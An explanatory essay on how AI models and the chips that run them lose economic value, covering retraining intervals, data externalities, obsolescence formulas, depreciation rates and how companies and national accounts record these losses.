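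Sharing one set of weights also makes repairs much cheaper. In the earlier example, where one retraining cost $50,000 and monthly losses grew by $1,000 every month, the best interval was ten months and the average cost $10,000 a month. If 100 offices share the model and each has the same losses, the total grows by $100,000 every month, but one retraining still costs $50,000. The best interval is then

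√(2 × 50,000 / 100,000) = 1 month

and the cost per office falls to $1,000 a month. A hundred trucks would need a hundred separate repairs. A widely used model can therefore be much more up to date than one that serves a single office, as long as the same new version suits everyone.

### How easily the owner can spot the decline

A mechanic can measure a tire's wear by inspecting it, but inspecting a model's weights doesn't show how outdated the model is, because the weights haven't changed. The quality of its writing doesn't show this either, since an answer based on last year's law reads as smoothly as one based on this year's. The owner has to compare the model's answers with answers that are correct now. A lender may wait months to learn whether borrowers repay, and the maker of a chatbot may never learn which answers were correct.

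That supports the claim that AI can deteriorate invisibly, but how noticeable the deterioration is depends on the task. If a spam filter stops working, its users notice within hours. AI is also easier to inspect than machines in some ways. A developer can record every input and output and run thousands of test questions overnight, while finding a crack inside a steel beam can require special equipment and a skilled inspector.

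### What the owner can undo

A truck's owner can replace worn parts, though the rest of the truck is still old. A model's owner can restore a saved copy of the weights, but that solves only some problems.

| Problem | Does a saved copy help? | What else might help? |
|---|---|---|
| A new version is worse than the old one | Yes, the owner can go back to the old weights | Retraining with better data |
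| The world has changed | No | New data or current documents |
| Later models have collapsed | Yes, if the developer kept the original human data | Fresh human data |
| People have stopped publishing about a subject | Only for older facts | Paying experts to write |
| A rival has a better model | No | Building a better one or cutting the price |

The fourth problem may be the hardest to repair, because no archive contains the questions that people would have asked in public if they hadn't asked a chatbot instead.

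Unlike a worn tire, an outdated model can become useful again without repair if the conditions it was trained on return, as sometimes happens with the seasons.

### Damage to data that other companies use

Wear on a truck mostly harms its owner. An AI system can also affect data that other companies rely on, and the company using the system has little reason to take this into account. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. *Generative AI and Data Quality* studies this externality with the moving-target model described earlier, in which firms learn from records of one another's decisions.

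An AI system's decisions add less information to the record than people's do, because they partly repeat what is already there. Suppose a person and an AI system have equally good new observations, but the person relies on the observation alone while the AI gives equal weight to its observation and the record. The AI's decision then reflects its new observation half as strongly as the person's does. If both decisions are recorded with the same amount of noise, the AI's adds a quarter as much information, because information is proportional to the square of the signal's strength.

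In the main simulation, AI's own observations are also much less precise than human ones, with a precision of 8 on a scale where human observations have 100. If the shared record has a precision of 72 on that scale, which is within the simulation's range, AI gives its own observation a weight of 8/(8 + 72), or 10%. The square of that weight is 1%, so an AI decision would add about 1% as much to the record as a human one.

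In this theory, the harm comes from losing the observations people stop making once AI has taken over the work. The AI systems can already distinguish human records from AI records, so they don't mistake synthetic data for real data. Labeling or filtering AI text would not bring the missing observations back.

The best policy in the theory depends on how much competition there is:

- If many companies sell AI at cost, firms use too much of it, because each firm gets the full benefit of switching to AI while everyone shares the loss of data. A tax on AI corrects this.
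- A single seller charges more than cost, which already discourages use. In the paper's simulations the price is so high that firms use too little AI, so a subsidy is better.

A government could also limit an AI's access to old records, which would make the AI rely more on its own observations. In the theory, this can raise welfare even though it makes each AI decision worse.

These recommendations depend heavily on the 8% figure, which comes from matching the simulation to an experiment in which image generators trained repeatedly on their own output. Their error measure (FID) rose by about 300%, the smallest rise in three such experiments. But image generators in a closed loop may be a poor guide to AI that helps run a business. The paper acknowledges that AI may add much more new information in areas such as materials research, and that models with better reasoning could raise the figure.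 If AI produced good enough data, using it would improve the shared record, and the theory would favor a subsidy even with full competition.

Physical capital can damage shared resources too. Heavy trucks wear out public roads, which is why some governments charge them by weight, and fishing boats can leave fewer fish for everyone else. Harm to shared data is a new example of the same problem, but it is harder to measure than road damage.

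### Losing value to better models

Better rivals cause a different kind of loss, obsolescence. Suppose a translation model gets 90 out of 100 sentences right in both 2025 and 2026, but a better rival forces its owner to cut the price from $10 to $2. The owner earns 80% less from each sale, although the model hasn't deteriorated. Retraining the model on newer text might not recover any of that income.

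*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* combines several causes of lost value in one formula:

δ = δ₀ + δ₁g + δ₂ × max(0, gap)

- δ₀ is a fixed rate for wear on servers and upkeep of the code.
- g is how fast the best available technology improves each year, and δ₁ is how strongly this reduces the value of a firm's AI.
- The gap is how far the firm has fallen behind the leader, measured as the logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the firm's. δ₂ is the penalty for falling behind. The "max" means that the leader pays no penalty.

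The multiplier δ₁ is the 1 + θ(1 − 1/N) described earlier. The paper sets the number of firms, N, to 4 and customers' readiness to switch to a more capable model, θ, to 2.5, which makes δ₁ equal to 2.875. It also sets δ₀ to 0.08, g to 0.10 and δ₂ to 0.6. A firm that is level with the leader then has

δ = 0.08 + (2.875 × 0.10) + (0.6 × 0) = 0.3675

or about 37% a year. Almost four fifths of this comes from progress in the best available technology. If that progress stopped, only the 8% would be left.

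If the firm stops improving while its rivals continue at 10% a year, the gap grows by 0.1 each year and the decline speeds up.

| Years since the firm stopped improving | Gap | Depreciation rate δ | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 43% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 49% | 43% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 55% | 25% |

(δ is a continuous rate, which applies to a value that shrinks throughout the year. A steady rate of 37% therefore means a loss of about 31% over a full year.)

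The paper also simulates what happens when one of four equal firms becomes much better at research, as if it had raised its research investment by half. The other three firms' models keep improving, yet their depreciation rates rise above 40%, and the leader takes nearly the whole market within five years. But the simulation assumes the other firms don't change their investment policies in response. Real companies would probably spend more, copy the leader's methods or cut prices.

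### How far to trust the formula

The formula plausibly explains why a working model can lose its value. The numbers are much less convincing, because they are assumptions and some of them conflict.

The paper bases the 8% on a five-year write-off for chips, but writing off a chip in equal amounts over five years takes 20% of its cost each year. The paper also reports a starting depreciation rate of about 23% in its simulation, although the values above give 37%.

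The multiplier of 2.875 may be too high as well. According to the paper, the value of a firm's capability is proportional to s(1 − s)/K, where s is the firm's market share and K is its capability. Suppose one of four equal firms keeps the same capability for a year. Its market share falls from 25% to about 21%, so s(1 − s) falls from 0.188 to 0.164. Since K is unchanged, the value of the firm's capability falls by about 13%, less than half of what the multiplier implies.

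But 10% a year may be far too slow for progress in AI. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, cites studies in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months. Even halving every 16 months means that efficiency grows at a continuous rate of about 52% a year. With g at 0.52, the formula gives a δ of about 1.6, and a firm that stood still would lose roughly 80% of its AI's value in a year. This shows how much the result depends on g, which nobody has measured well. It isn't a forecast, because customers may not value efficiency gains that highly.

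The same theory covers companies that build products on top of someone else's model. A company might sell a tool for asking questions about PDF documents, for example, and lose its customers when the underlying model can read PDFs by itself. The value of such a product falls at the rate

μ + ξg

unless the company adds new features fast enough. Here μ is ordinary decay, and ξ is the extent to which the product overlaps with what the main model is learning to do. With g at 10%, a product with complete overlap (ξ = 1) loses an extra 10% a year, and one with little overlap (ξ = 0.2) loses an extra 2%. This resembles what happens to a maker of car navigation units when phones come with free maps.

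### Do customers stay?

Little good evidence exists on how long real models keep their price or users. Researchers have measured how long scientists keep using particular models, but scientists are a small part of the market. The best-known companies also tend to report total users or revenue, which can rise even while people abandon every old model for a newer one from the same company.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its first public sale of shares, has drawn attention to what obsolescence could cost. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's customers can leave at any time, while it has committed to buying billions of dollars of computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion. By his reading, Anthropic also warns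 in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

This fits the theory that companies must keep improving just to hold their place. But customers' right to leave isn't evidence that they do leave, or of how soon. A business that has built its software around one company's models may stay with that company for years, switching to each new version. The old models then become obsolete quickly, even though the company keeps its customers.

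### Chips are physical capital too

The physical chips that run AI models also lose value quickly. Epoch AI assumes that computing hardware loses about 30% of its value a year, a figure it takes from a 2020 paper by Ostrouchov and colleagues. It attributes the loss to both physical failures and the arrival of better chips.

Many companies write off their chips in equal amounts over five or six years, but some investors argue that three years would be more realistic. These schedules differ widely from each other and from a steady 30% loss.

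| Age of chip | Steady loss of 30% a year | Written off over three years | Written off over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 70% | 67% | 83% |
| 3 years | 34% | 0% | 50% |
| 5 years | 17% | 0% | 17% |

If chips lose 30% of their value each year, a six-year depreciation schedule overstates their value in the early years, but a three-year schedule values them at zero when they are still worth about a third of their original price.

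The assumed useful life of AI chips can have a large effect on reported profits. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* estimates that a rack of 72 chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including about $3 million for the rack itself and the rest for buildings, power and cooling. Depreciating the rack over three years means charging $1 million a year, while depreciating it over six means charging $500,000. If the chips last only three years, a company that assumes six will overstate its profits, then may have to record a large loss when it retires them early.

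According to the paper, some of these worries are overstated because the chips can pay for themselves quickly. Cloud companies quote $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent a comparable rack, and running it costs about $200,000. At those prices, a fully rented rack recovers its cost within a year. But the calculation depends on full use and high prices, and large customers often negotiate discounts. Even a profitable owner has to keep buying new chips, which leaves less cash for shareholders.

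Progress in software can also make old chips more useful. In Epoch AI's model, hardware improvements only benefit companies that buy new chips, whereas a better algorithm can run on all the chips they already have. Suppose a data center loses 30% of its computing power in a year, but better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result. The remaining computing power can then do 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 times as much as the whole center could a year earlier. A five-year-old chip could produce better results than when it was new, even while selling for a fraction of its original price. A frozen model's abilities are mostly fixed, so it tends to fall behind newer models as software improves.

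### The available rates

Researchers often have to assume a depreciation rate for AI because nobody has measured one. For example, Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, studied how AI affects the skills that Chinese companies ask for in 14 million job advertisements. They measured each company's AI knowledge by its stock of AI patents and assumed that this knowledge loses 15% of its value each year, as is common in research on innovation. They then repeated the analysis with 20% and 30%. A hundred patents from five years ago count as 44 at the lowest rate and 17 at the highest. The main results barely changed, which makes them more credible but means they can't show which rate is right.

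The table compares this rate with the others. The half-lives assume that each rate stays the same from year to year.

| Asset | Loss per year | Half-life | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from Reddit's history forum | 0.4% | Over 100 years | Measured over less than seven years, then extrapolated |
| Text from all of Reddit | 8.1% | 8.2 years | Measured |
| Reddit text about hockey | 21.7% | 2.8 years | Measured |
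| A typical US public company's data, for forecasting its revenue | 76% | Just under 6 months | Estimated with an economic model |
| Data under accounting rules | 6.6% or 30% | 10 or 1.9 years | Convention |
| Computing hardware, according to Epoch AI | About 30% | 1.9 years | Taken from earlier research |
| Companies' AI patents, according to Chen and colleagues | 15–30% | 4.3–1.9 years | Assumed |
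| AI of a firm level with its rivals, in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* | 31% | 1.9 years | Theory with assumed values |

A rate of about 30% appears four times, but this is much weaker evidence than four matching measurements would be. One figure is an accounting convention, another is the top of an assumed range, a third comes from a theory whose inputs could easily have been different, and the fourth is for hardware. None of them measures how quickly the price of a trained model falls.

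The measured rates are for training data, and most aren't very fast. Larger datasets lose a bigger share of their value, so the training data for a leading language model probably loses value faster than the table suggests. But physical capital can lose value quickly too. The OECD gives the example of a car that sells for 20% less after six months. At that rate, it would lose 36% of its value in a year, more than any text in the table.

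"Rapid" therefore describes only some AI assets well. Physical capital also varies, from office buildings that last for generations to AI chips that may be obsolete in a few years. Comparing a language model with a lathe tends to exaggerate the difference between AI and physical capital. It would be fairer to compare the model with the chips it runs on, since both compete with new versions that arrive every year or so.

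The rates also don't measure how predictable the losses are. An asset that loses exactly 76% every year is much easier to plan for than one that has a one in ten chance each year of losing 80% and otherwise loses nothing, even though the second asset's average loss is only 8%. To test whether AI depreciates less predictably than machines, researchers would need to follow many models and compare the spread of their losses with the spread for individual machines.

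### How the losses appear in company accounts

A company that builds an AI model often records no depreciation on it. Under IAS 38, the international accounting standard for intangible assets, a company must treat research spending as an immediate cost. It can record development spending as an asset only if it meets strict conditions, such as showing that the product is technically feasible and will probably earn money. Farach and colleagues note that these rules keep most AI systems that companies develop for themselves off their balance sheets.

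Suppose a company spends $300 million to train a model, which then earns $250 million a year for two years before becoming worthless. Ignoring other costs, the accounts could look like this:

| | Profit in year 1 | Profit in year 2 | Yearly depreciation charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company counts training as an immediate cost | −$50 million | $250 million | None |
| The company records the model as an asset with a two-year life | $100 million | $100 million | $150 million |

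The total profit is $200 million either way. But in the first case the accounts show no depreciation, even though the model lost all its value in two years. The company also appears to lose money in the first year and do extremely well in the second, when the model may be close to obsolete. If the company trains a larger model every year, the cost of the next one can hide the profit from the previous one.

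An AI developer's profits are difficult to compare with a trucking company's. To calculate its profits, the trucking company deducts the decline in value of its old trucks, while the AI developer may instead deduct the full cost of a model that hasn't earned anything yet. Investors in either company would want to know how long its assets will keep earning money, but the AI developer's accounts may contain no estimate of this.

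### How national statistics count them

Companies and national statisticians can account for AI training differently. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* gives the example of OpenAI training a new model on Amazon's computers. OpenAI treats this as a research expense, which can reduce its reported profit, but US national statisticians count it as investment in intellectual property, so it adds directly to gross domestic product (GDP).

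Statisticians who count a model as an asset must also estimate its depreciation. The draft of the 2025 System of National Accounts, the latest international rules, counts only normal obsolescence as depreciation, so they would record an unforeseen loss in a separate account.

This division could matter a lot for AI. Suppose statisticians expect a $300 million model to lose its value evenly over three years, but an unexpected breakthrough makes it worthless after one. The national accounts would show $100 million of depreciation and put the remaining $200 million in the separate account. Official depreciation rates for AI could therefore look as steady as those for trucks, even if models lost their value suddenly.
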